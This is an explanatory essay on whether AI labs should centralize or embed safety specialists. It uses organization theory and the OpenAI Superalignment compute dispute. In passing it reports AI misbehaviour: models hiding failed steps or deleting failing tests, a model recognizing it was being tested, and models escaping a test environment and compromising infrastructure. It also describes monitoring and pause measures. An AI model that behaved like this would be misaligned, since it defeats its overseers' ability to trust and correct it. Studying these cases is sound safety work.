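# Centralized versus embedded organization of safety work in AI labs

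## The four arrangements and the work they organize

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a single vice president, as Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED. Every AI lab has to decide where its safety specialists work and whom they answer to. It can keep them in their own team, place them inside the teams that train models and build products, or do some of both. It can also employ few specialists or none and make every team responsible for safety.

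The word "safety" covers several jobs in these companies. Some staff try to keep a model from helping people build weapons or break into computers. Others work on alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. Many firms use the name responsible AI for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety in their products. The organization chart matters mainly because these jobs fall at different points in a model's development, and a specialist who arrives after the relevant point can often do very little.

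### One model from data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages a language model goes through when a lab plans to sell it as an assistant.

Work starts when developers and data workers collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. The safety task at this stage is to filter out harmful material, private information and dangerous knowledge. Someone has to decide what to remove, since a text on how viruses spread can help a nurse as well as someone who intends harm.

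Pretraining comes next. The model learns general patterns from the filtered data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A lab will be reluctant to restart such an expensive run because a specialist has found a gap in the filter. Anyone who wants to influence the training data therefore has to reach the data team before the run begins.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The reward may be based on people's preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. The safety task at this stage is designing the rewards, because a model rewarded only for finishing a job may learn to do it in ways nobody wanted. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until they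 are satisfied with the results, so this stage consists of many small decisions, few of which would ever reach an executive.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes adding a formal step at this point. Labs should have to produce structured safety documentation, it argues, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, the company's term for the most capable systems. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration for now.

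Evaluation includes tests for dangerous abilities. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 rulebook for severe risks, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" while still in development, OpenAI must also add safeguards during development, regardless of its release plans, so a test result can change how training proceeds. OpenAI first applied the "Critical" threshold in September 2026, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

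OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) supplements fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to bring out bad behavior. The extra methods are used because results from tests before release do not reliably predict how risky or useful a system will be in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap.

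Before the public sees the model, the lab's own staff use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this period as lasting weeks or months. For GPT-4 it lasted about six months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available in-house from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure and private code, and few outsiders examine them. The safety task is to monitor the model and step in when it misbehaves. Delaney and colleagues note that under California's frontier AI law, developers should review whether their protections are adequate when they decide to use a model extensively in-house, as well as when they decide to release it.

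OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff saw unwanted behavior that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, changed the training, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI had to coordinate testing, training, monitoring and the decision to pause, which in a large company may belong to four different managers.

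The launch review comes last and covers the tests and decisions between a finished model and its release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the protocols for the launch decision as determining whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. A lab can therefore restrict a release instead of simply approving or rejecting it. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Labs continue monitoring after release and use the findings in later updates.

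In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's own safeguards among three stages of work, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. But the stages often overlap, and the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, blur the boundaries further, because tests before deployment reveal little about how an agent will behave once it is running. A lab that assigns its safety staff to the transitions between stages should therefore expect some problems to arise at other points.

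### Four ways to place the specialists

A **standalone safety team** is separate from the teams that train models or build products, and has its own head, budget and agenda. Its members might spend a year developing a method for detecting deception and then offer it to the people who run training.

**Embedded safety staff** work inside a model or product team and usually report to its manager. They attend that team's meetings and work in its code, so they may see a new reward function before the training run that uses it.

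**Hub and spoke** combines the two. A central safety team sets standards, maintains expertise, and assigns people to the model and product teams. Those people may report only to the head of the central team or to two managers, which is known as dual reporting.

An **every-team policy** makes safety part of everyone's job, a view Elon Musk has stated in nearly those words. The lab then has only a small separate safety function or none.

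These four arrangements are idealized, and a lab can combine them. It can run a standalone team for long-term research, for example, and embed other specialists in its product teams. A person's job title does not always show which arrangement they work under.

### Where people work, who manages them, who decides

People debating these arrangements often conflate three questions: where a person works each day, who manages that person, and who makes the decision if that person objects.

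Suppose a specialist who sits with the post-training team notices, because of that seat, that a new reward encourages the model to hide failed steps. The team lead wants to carry on because launch is three weeks away. How much the specialist risks by pressing the point depends on the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. Whoever has the authority to stop the run decides whether it continues, and that person may never have met the specialist.

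| Arrangement | Where safety staff work | Who manages them | Who usually decides when they object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone safety team | In their own team | The head of safety | An executive or committee above both teams |
| Embedded safety staff | In a model or product team | That team's manager | That team's manager, unless a rule sends the objection higher |
| Hub and spoke | Some at the center, some in model and product teams | The central safety head, sometimes with a product lead | The team's manager at first, then an executive or committee if the central team takes it up |
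| Every-team policy | In every team | Each person's ordinary manager | The same manager |

The last column shows only the usual case. A standalone team need not have a veto, and a lab could give one to embedded staff.

A dispute about OpenAI in August 2026 shows how people can confuse these questions. The Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leaders for these subjects all reported to the head of safety. Much of the two accounts is compatible, because the newspaper mostly described where the work was done and the company largely described who managed it.

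Neither account established who decides. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Moving a biology specialist from one team to another doesn't change that procedure, though it may change the information the Safety Advisory Group receives.

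Safety assessors can even work inside a lab while an outside organization employs and manages them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that assessors from METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations would examine its models and safeguards in a secure environment on its premises.

### What counts as influence

Influence is how much safety staff change which models a lab trains, how it trains them, when it releases them, or what resources it gives to safety. The test is a result that someone could check, such as a changed training run, a changed launch date, or chips or money received for safety work.

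Headcount doesn't measure a safety team's influence. One person who gets a reward rewritten has more influence than a hundred specialists whose findings don't change any training run. Publicity doesn't measure influence either. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of the company's computing power, then dissolved the team in May 2024, as TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts. The pledge itself was publicity, and only computing power that the team received and could use would count as a resource.

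Some results from 2026 do qualify as changes. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet safety standards, EconoTimes reported. In August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. It also put its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

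It is harder to tell whose influence led to these pauses. SecurityWeek gives two causes for the August delays. One was an internal evaluation, a form of ordinary safety work, which found that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. The other was an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That incident would probably have alarmed managers under any arrangement. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. The pauses show that the company could stop, but they are weak evidence for any particular way of organizing safety staff.

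Better evidence would show the plan before someone objected, the objection, and the plan afterwards, but outsiders seldom see all three. Public evidence will also tend to understate what embedded staff achieve, because a delayed launch makes the news, while a reward function that someone fixed after talking to a colleague at the next desk leaves hardly any record.

### The case for each side

The first argument for embedding is timing. By the time a finished model reaches launch review, the lab has already filtered the data, paid for pretraining and chosen the rewards. A reviewer at that point can ask for a delay or an extra safeguard, but can rarely ask for a different model. A specialist inside the training team hears of a plan while it is still easy to change, and helps make the small decisions that never reach a committee. This matters more when labs move quickly. Zeff reported that Mark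 Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff the company was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. A central function can also become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, according to TNW, because the people who write the assessments are not those closest to the models.

Advocates of separation reply that early knowledge is of little use if the person who has it cannot risk acting on it. A specialist may depend for pay and promotion on a manager who must ship in three weeks. TNW reported that critics of OpenAI's merger argue that a safety team inside research has less independence than one that reports separately, and less leverage to delay or block a product. Work on the risks of future models will also keep losing time to the current launch unless someone with a separate budget protects it. A named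 team can also be held to account. If one group handles biology and another handles cybersecurity, there may be nobody who sees the whole risk, and regulators may not know whom to ask afterwards.

The case for embedding is mostly about where people work, while the case for separation is mostly about who manages them and who makes the decisions. In principle, a lab could do both. It could seat a specialist with the training team, let the head of safety set that person's pay, and send the specialist's objections to a committee that can stop a training run. The two sides would still disagree about whether a specialist's judgment stays independent after a year among colleagues with a launch date, and whether a manager in another part of the company can tell.

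## Differentiation and integration: the theory of specialists in firms

Manufacturers argued about where to put their specialists long before AI labs existed. A chemical company in the 1960s employed research chemists who might wait years for a result, salespeople who wanted an answer for a customer that week, and factory managers who disliked any change to a process that worked. Each group was good at its job partly because it thought differently from the others, but this also made it hard for them to bring out a product together. Management researchers have studied this problem for about sixty years. Labs can learn a good deal from their findings about where specialists keep up their expertise and where they coordinate well, but much less about how to handle a specialist who thinks the product should not ship.

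### Firms that had both

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School set out the problem in a 1967 article, "Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations". They compared six industrial firms, using questionnaires and interviews with senior executives to study each firm's sales, production and R&D units, according to the podcast Talking About Organizations. All six made plastics, and both the science and the customers' demands were changing quickly.

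Differentiation is how much a firm's units differ in goals, time horizon and habits. The two researchers scored each unit on four things: how formal its structure was (for example, how closely managers supervised people and how often they reviewed the work), whether members put the task or good relations with colleagues first, how soon members expected results, and which goals got most of their attention, such as scientific progress, cost or customers. A firm was highly differentiated if its units' scores were far apart.

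Integration is how well the firm combines the units' work. The researchers measured it by asking managers how well each pair of units collaborated when the job required it. They measured performance by changes in profits and sales over five years and by the share of current sales from new products.

The most successful firms had a lot of both differentiation and integration. One would expect a trade-off between the two, because people who think alike usually find it easier to cooperate. Six firms in one industry make a small sample, and profits rise and fall for many reasons, so the result supports the general idea better than it supports any exact amount of either quality.

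*Organization and environment* (Lawrence and Lorsch, 1967) extended the comparison to the food and packaging industries. The packaging firms made containers with a stable technology for customers whose needs changed slowly. The best-performing packaging firm was much less differentiated and coordinated its work through the ordinary chain of command. This contrast became a founding case for contingency theory, the view that the best structure for a firm depends on its surroundings.

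An AI lab's environment looks much more like that of the plastics industry than that of the container industry. By this theory, a lab should want its safety researchers to differ from its product engineers, and should expect to spend time and money coordinating their work. A researcher who worries about models two years away and an engineer who has a launch in three weeks will irritate each other. If the lab solves this by making the researcher think like the engineer, it loses some of what it hired the researcher for.

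The successful plastics firms relied on integrators, people or whole departments whose job was to connect the work of other units. Good integrators partly shared the outlook of each unit, and colleagues listened to them more for their knowledge than for their rank. They also worked through disagreements openly, while people in weaker firms more often smoothed conflicts over or let a superior impose an answer.

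In a hub-and-spoke lab, the person the central safety team assigns to post-training has much the same job. They have to understand the reinforcement learning code well enough that the engineers ask for their opinion, and know enough current safety research for that opinion to be useful. Few people can do both, which limits how many of these positions a lab can fill well.

### How closely the work is connected

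How much integration a firm needs depends on how its units rely on each other. The sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence in *Organizations in Action*, also published in 1967.

Under pooled interdependence, units have little direct contact but contribute to the same firm and draw on the same resources. Two product teams at a lab may share only a supply of chips and the company's reputation. Common rules are usually enough to coordinate them. A central team can write one policy on personal data and expect both teams to follow it.

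Sequential interdependence means that one unit's output is another's input. The data team hands its filtered text to the pretraining team, and months later the finished model goes to the launch reviewers. Managers coordinate this kind of work with plans and schedules, and a late handover delays every team further along.

Work is reciprocal when it passes back and forth between people. For example, a specialist writes a reward for a coding model, the training engineers run it, and they find that the model has learned to delete the tests it fails. The specialist rewrites the reward, and the model finds another way to cheat. Each step depends on what went wrong in the last one, so nobody can schedule the work in advance, and people have to adjust to each other as they go. Thompson regarded this as the most demanding form of coordination and argued that firms should therefore group people with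 reciprocal work together first.

Safety work in a lab includes all of these, sometimes within one person's week. A written standard that works well for personal data will do little to help with reward design, so an arrangement that succeeds for one may not work for the other.

### Department or project team

Thomas Allen, who studied engineers at MIT, described the choice more precisely. A specialist can stay in a department with colleagues from the same field and report to its head, or join a project team and report to the manager of one product. In an AI lab, the first option would be a standalone safety team, and the second would be embedding safety specialists in project teams.

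Allen (1986), in *Organizational Structure, Information Technology and R&D Productivity*, starts from two reasons engineers need to talk to each other. They have to coordinate their current work, since one person's design depends on another's. They also have to keep up with their own field, which Allen's earlier research had found they do far more by talking to colleagues than by any other means. A project team makes coordination easy but slowly cuts its members off from their field, while a department keeps them current but makes the project harder to run.

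Older evidence supports the same conclusion. PMI's *The Suitability of Matrix Management for Development Projects* summarizes a study by Donald Marquis of 38 firms doing government-funded R&D. Projects under departmental management rated slightly higher on technical quality than those run by project teams, but they usually ran late and over budget. Project teams did better on cost and schedule.

Allen's rule depends on three quantities:

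- dK/dt, the rate at which knowledge in the specialty changes
- T, the length of the individual's assignment to the project
- I, the interdependence of the project's parts

Allen plots the rate at which a field's knowledge changes (dK/dt) against the length of a specialist's assignment (T) and divides the plot with a diagonal line. Specialists above the line, who come from fast-moving fields and have long assignments, should stay in their department and work with the project manager from there. Those below it should join the project team. A specialist who leaves a fast-moving field for six weeks misses very little, but one who leaves for three years learns the project's problems very well and loses touch with the field. When the parts of the project depend heavily on each other, the line moves outward and more specialists belong in the project team.

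The rule applies to individuals, so one project can have some specialists in the team and others in their departments. Allen observed that industry normally did the opposite. Companies considered only how long a project would last, leaving engineers in their departments if it would take six months or a year and forming a team if it would take several years. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare include the same criticism and add that firms ignore how fast a technology is developing, even though they can often measure it. A lab makes this mistake if it permanently moves a safety researcher into a product team only because the product will be around for years.

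Departments have their own risk when their membership stays the same for a long time. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) examined this problem in 50 R&D groups.

Allen (2001) later complicated the rule in *Organizing for Product Development* by adding a fourth quantity, the need for contact with the market. Project teams respond faster when customers' demands shift. A lab that releases models every few weeks therefore has a commercial reason to move people, including safety staff, into product teams, whether or not this improves safety.

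The other change concerns computers. Allen expected in 1986 that they would make coordination easier but do little to keep engineers current, because engineers seldom learned from documents and needed a colleague to explain things. He concluded that departments would more often be the right choice. Language models weaken that argument somewhat, because they can explain a paper in conversation. But they cannot pass on what a colleague discovered yesterday and has not written down, which may be the most useful knowledge in a fast-moving field.

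### Three safety jobs under the rule

Allen gave no formula, so applying the rule with numbers takes an assumption. Suppose a lab scores each quantity from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and a specialist belongs in a department when

dK/dt + T > I + 3.

The left side is the danger of losing touch with the field and the right side is the need to coordinate. The 3 is arbitrary, and a lab would have to adjust it from experience. Plausible scores for three kinds of safety work might look like this:

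| Job | Rate of change | Length of assignment | Interdependence | Comparison | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 > 5 | Department |
| Design of training rewards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 < 8 | Project team |
| Red-teaming before launch | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 < 6 | Project team, during the tests |

Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to learn how it produces its outputs. Their methods change quickly, and a line of research can last for years. They can often use last month's version of a model, so their work depends little on the progress of the current training run. Under the rule, they clearly belong in a department.

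Reward design is reciprocal work in Thompson's sense. The specialist and the training engineers keep changing each other's plans, so interdependence gets the highest score. An assignment might cover one model's post-training and last a few months. The field changes, but much of what the designer needs to know is specific to that model and its training tasks, and the designer learns it by sitting with the people who run the training.

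Red-teamers attack a model before launch to find out how it can misbehave. New attacks appear all the time, but testing one model may take only a few weeks. The testers need access and answers from the product team but don't have to help the team redesign the product.

The red-teaming result is fragile. If the lab replaces the 3 in the formula with 1, the comparison becomes 5 against 4 and the testers belong in a department, while the other two jobs don't move. The result also flips if the lab assigns a tester to the same product for years, because T then rises from 1 to 5. A lab could reasonably have testers join a product team for each round of tests and return to their department afterwards.

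So a single arrangement won't suit all of a lab's safety work. If the lab centralizes everyone, its reward designers will hear about problems late, but if it embeds everyone, its interpretability researchers will spend their time on the current product and fall behind their field.

The result for red-teamers is odd, though, because it suggests that during the tests they should report to the manager of the product they are trying to break. The formula does not account for the objection that this manager would prefer them to find nothing.

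### Specialists with two managers

Many firms avoid the choice by giving a specialist both a department head and a project manager. Management writers call this dual reporting a matrix, and some hub-and-spoke labs use it. Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen asked which manager should control what.

In *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, Katz and Allen (1981) surveyed more than 2,000 people on 201 project teams in ten organizations, including government laboratories, nonprofits and companies in aerospace, electronics and consumer goods. They kept the 104 projects in which at least a quarter of the members had two managers. Engineers rated on a seven-point scale which manager had more influence over the details of their work, over their pay and promotion, over who joined the project, and in the organization at large. Senior managers, usually four or five per project,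 then rated whether the project was performing above, at or below their expectations.

Influence was rarely balanced between department heads and project managers. Department heads had more influence over pay and promotion in almost 80% of the projects, while project managers controlled the details of the work in more than half. Yet projects did best when engineers saw the two managers as having about equal influence over these internal matters taken together.

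Projects were rated highest when the project manager had more influence in the wider organization than the department head, and lowest when their influence was balanced, although Katz and Allen had expected balance to be best here too. Because success might have given those project managers their influence, Katz and Allen looked separately at managers who had been on the project for less than two years, too short a time to build a reputation from it. The pattern was the same. Projects averaged 3.56 out of 5 when such a manager had more influence than the department head, 3.22 when the department head had more, and 3.07 when neither did.

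The pair published a revised analysis in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 1985, covering 86 teams in nine organizations. Shared influence over pay and promotion was again associated with better performance. Teams performed best when the project manager had more influence in the organization and the department head had more influence over technical details. The 1981 paper also favored a strong project manager, but it favored balanced influence over technical details, by a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

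If a lab followed the 1985 result, the head of safety would lead on technical safety questions, the product lead would have more influence with executives, and the two would jointly decide an embedded specialist's raise. The raise also has to look like a joint decision. The 1981 paper describes "paper matrix" organizations, where the chart shows two managers but engineers believe that only one of them matters. If only one manager announces a raise, the engineer will conclude that this manager decides raises, even if the other had an equal say. A head of safety who helps set an embedded specialist's pay but never discusses it with them may get little loyalty from the specialist.

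### From internal consultant to team member

A recent case concerns data scientists, who pose many of the same problems as safety specialists. They are scarce, their field moves fast, and other people own the products they work on. In *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team*, Stray, Østvold and colleagues (2026) studied a Norwegian bank and insurer with about 2,300 employees. They conducted 18 interviews with 15 people and observed two teams for ten days each.

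The firm's data scientists had traditionally worked outside the software teams, and staff called them "internal consultants". The company then set up a temporary team of seven, with two data scientists as full members, to build AI into existing products. Team members said this removed their main source of delay, waiting for people elsewhere to fix things. An established product team of about ten people also took on a permanent data scientist during the study.

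The differences between the professions did not go away. Developers considered a task finished once data moved through the system, while data scientists thought the assessment of quality began at that point and would ask whether 95% accuracy was good enough. Sitting together every day helped with this, but it could not fix a conflict over programming languages that came from a company-wide technical standard. The data scientists wrote in Python, but the company's production systems and security rules required Java, so developers had to rewrite finished work. Eleven of the 15 people raised this problem.

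Most of the new trouble appeared between the two teams. The AI team was building a tool that the product team would eventually own, and it needed that team to approve its code changes. The AI team worked on the tool full-time, but the product team had not included it in its own plan, and approvals came slowly. Once, the AI team connected a component to an application that advisers used every day, and the disruption surprised the product team's developers because only the product managers had been meeting regularly. After the product team moved to the floor directly below, one member said, "Whether it's another floor or another city, it's basically the same."

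For safety work, the case suggests that moving a specialist into a team removes delays within that team but not delays between it and other teams. A safety engineer in post-training may still wait weeks for the data team. To reduce delays between teams, Stray and colleagues recommend that both teams include the joint work in their plans, that the receiving team leave time for it, and that the specific people who depend on each other sit together. They stopped collecting data before the product team took over the tool, so the case shows how people experienced the work and where it stalled, but not whether the product turned out better.

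The data scientists also had an easier position than many safety specialists, because everyone at the bank wanted their part of the tool to work and their job didn't include arguing against its release.

### Safety professionals in industry

Mines, factories and construction firms have long employed safety professionals who do have to say such things. In 2017, David Provan, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, safety researchers in Australia, reviewed more than 100 publications to find what shapes these professionals' influence. Their paper, *Bureaucracy, Influence and Beliefs*, identifies 25 factors and groups them as institutional, relational and individual.

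Institutional factors include regulation, company bureaucracy and the place of the safety function in the organization. Relational factors concern how the safety professional gets on with managers and workers. Individual factors include knowledge and beliefs about what makes work safe. The three researchers noted that few people had directly studied what safety professionals do day to day, so the review is more useful as a list of things to check than as a measure of which factor matters most.

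Relationships matter so much because most safety professionals advise line managers, who make the decisions. Whatever their formal position, advisers hear about a job before it starts if the site manager trusts them, and read about it in an incident report if the manager avoids them.

The same researchers later observed safety professionals at work for *An Ethnography of the Safety Professional's Dilemma* (2019). They distinguish safety work (activities people carry out in the name of safety) from the safety of work (whether the job is less likely to hurt someone). Audits, reports and meetings can fill a professional's week without making the job any safer. AI labs face the same temptation to focus on such activities, since it is easy to count completed assessment forms but hard to credit anyone in particular with a better training run.

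### Specialists whose job is to object

Researchers studying specialists in firms have judged an arrangement by how well it helps the firm make what it set out to make. Lawrence and Lorsch used profits, sales and new products. Marquis compared technical quality, cost and schedule, and Katz and Allen asked senior managers whether projects had met their expectations. None of them counted prevented accidents, and a safety specialist who rightly stopped a dangerous product would make most of their measures worse.

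This changes how a lab should read some of the results. Both versions of the matrix study found that a powerful project manager is good for the project. But in a dispute over whether to launch, the same arrangement gives the product lead the better connections to the executives who will settle it. The measure of integration has a similar weakness, because it relied on managers' reports of how well their units worked together. A product manager might report excellent relations with a safety reviewer who approves everything.

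The theory still applies to many safety disputes, because both sides often want the same thing. For example, a reward that trains a model to hide failed steps makes the product both worse and less safe. If the specialist can demonstrate the problem, the engineers will probably want to fix it, and the open argument that worked in the plastics firms should work here too.

Other disputes have no such solution. If the specialist wants three more months of tests and a competitor is about to release, more conversation may clarify each side's reasons, but one side will still lose. Studies of units that share a final goal offer little guidance on who should decide.

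A lab can fix Allen's rule fairly easily for red-teamers by letting the head of safety set their pay while they sit with the product team. This is harder for reward designers, because their work is so closely tied to the training team's that an outside manager will struggle to judge it. The matrix studies suggest that the product lead should help decide their pay. A lab that follows that advice will probably get better-designed rewards, but its designers will have more to lose when they object to a launch.

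## Access to models, compute and training decisions

To find a problem that would justify objecting to a launch, a safety specialist needs access to the model, compute to run it, early notice of training plans, and engineers who will answer questions. No position on a lab's organization chart guarantees any of these. OpenAI's Superalignment team had well-known leaders and a public promise of resources, but by most accounts it could not get the compute it requested.

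### Unreleased models and training logs

The people who run a lab's training systems and the security staff usually decide together who can use an unreleased model. The narrowest access lets a specialist type prompts and read answers. Wider access adds the model's written reasoning and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The widest access also includes checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and logs of what the model did on each training task and the reward it received.

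With prompts alone, a specialist can show that a model lies about failed steps, but not when in training it started to. Without logs and checkpoints, they will struggle to tell the training team which reward to fix. Some safety work also needs access to the model's internal activations, which a chat interface doesn't provide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect these activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute.

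Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discussed a similar case from Anthropic in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). A version of Claude Sonnet could recognize when it was being tested, which makes good test results hard to trust. Researchers studied this by steering the model (changing its activations directly), and this simple method worked better than more complex ones. A safety team without access to the activations could not have tried it.

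A lab can withhold access to a model without refusing a request for it. The training team can hand over the model only a week before launch, supply an older version, or leave the request in a queue. Late access is a problem because some failures appear only when people use a model for ordinary work, as OpenAI found with its long-running model in 2026.

Security can also be a good reason to restrict access. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training and brought it back with much tighter limits. From August 7 it allowed Astra to run only in higher-security environments, and many Astra jobs stayed paused until staff could move them there. OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment work first, so the people checking Astra did not have to wait for work on improving it to be moved.

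### The Superalignment team

Executives control computing power, usually through a budget. A safety team that gets too little computing power can still read papers and write policies, but it can't train its own models, and it may not be able to test whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one.

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan that they wanted to solve the problem by mid-2027. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, though it later proved hard to establish how that share was measured. Leike welcomed the promise at the time, writing that "20% of compute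 is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the promise had been a key part of recruiting many people.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on conversations with half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said that the team never received a special allocation, only a share of the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. That share never came close to 20%. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request extra "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other leaders, including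 chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. BTW Media relayed a similar account, in which OpenAI often refused the team's requests for even part of the compute it had promised.

The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a less capable model successfully controlled a more capable one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

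By then the team had lost Sutskever, its most powerful member. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after this. Sources also told him that nobody else on the team had enough political capital to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

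Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and had "reached a breaking point", as CNN (2024) reported. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security and monitoring. In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

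OpenAI then confirmed that it was breaking up the team and moving its members into other research groups, which a spokesperson told CNN would serve the team's goals better. The company said the change had begun weeks earlier. In Kahn's account, the roughly 25 remaining members learned after Leike resigned that OpenAI was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The two accounts can both be true if managers started moving people before announcing the change. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over the research on risks from more powerful models, according to Gizmodo (2024). By August, Schulman had left, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had gone.

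The claim that the team was short of compute is fairly solid, since Leike made it publicly under his own name. The accounts of who refused what, and why, come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources may have had a grievance, but some also feared losing their jobs or valuable equity if they talked.

### What 20% meant

In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "To date" fixes the amount in July 2023, and a lab's total compute can grow very quickly, so the promised amount could become much less than a fifth of the total. Many readers took the promise to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would use. The South China Morning Post, for example, ran a headline about the project using a fifth of the company's compute power.

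Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by then was 100 units, so that the pledge comes to 20 units. Suppose also that the company uses those 20 units evenly over four years, at 5 a year, while its total yearly use triples each year, from 100 units to 300, 900 and 2,700. The safety share then falls from 5% in the first year to about 0.2% in the fourth. Over all four years, safety work gets 20 of 4,000 units, or 0.5%.

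Other readings are possible. According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The first reading is reasonable because chips keep working after a company buys them, so a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023, reserved for four years, would supply about 20 units every year. The table applies the same invented growth figures to each reading.

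| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| A fifth of each year's use | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The most generous reading gives safety 40 times as much compute as the least generous.

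OpenAI's compute pledge set no yearly amounts, which makes it harder to say whether the company broke it. Kahn's sources compared what the team received with the full 20%, but the team lasted only ten months. If OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it owed very little by May 2024. OpenAI also promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work. Even if OpenAI kept the pledge, researchers who joined because of it had no yearly figure to cite when an executive turned down a request.

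### Safety compute in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the earlier one. It estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it). If a lab used 30 of every 100 units of compute on monitored inference, monitoring would take about 6 more. OpenAI added that the percentage varies a great deal from one job to another. The company will not charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

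Providing compute through a monitoring requirement has a practical advantage over the 2023 pledge. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. If that work triples, the compute for monitoring should roughly triple too, without anyone submitting a flex request. But this compute can only be used for monitoring, so researchers who want to train an experimental model to study deception still have to request compute.

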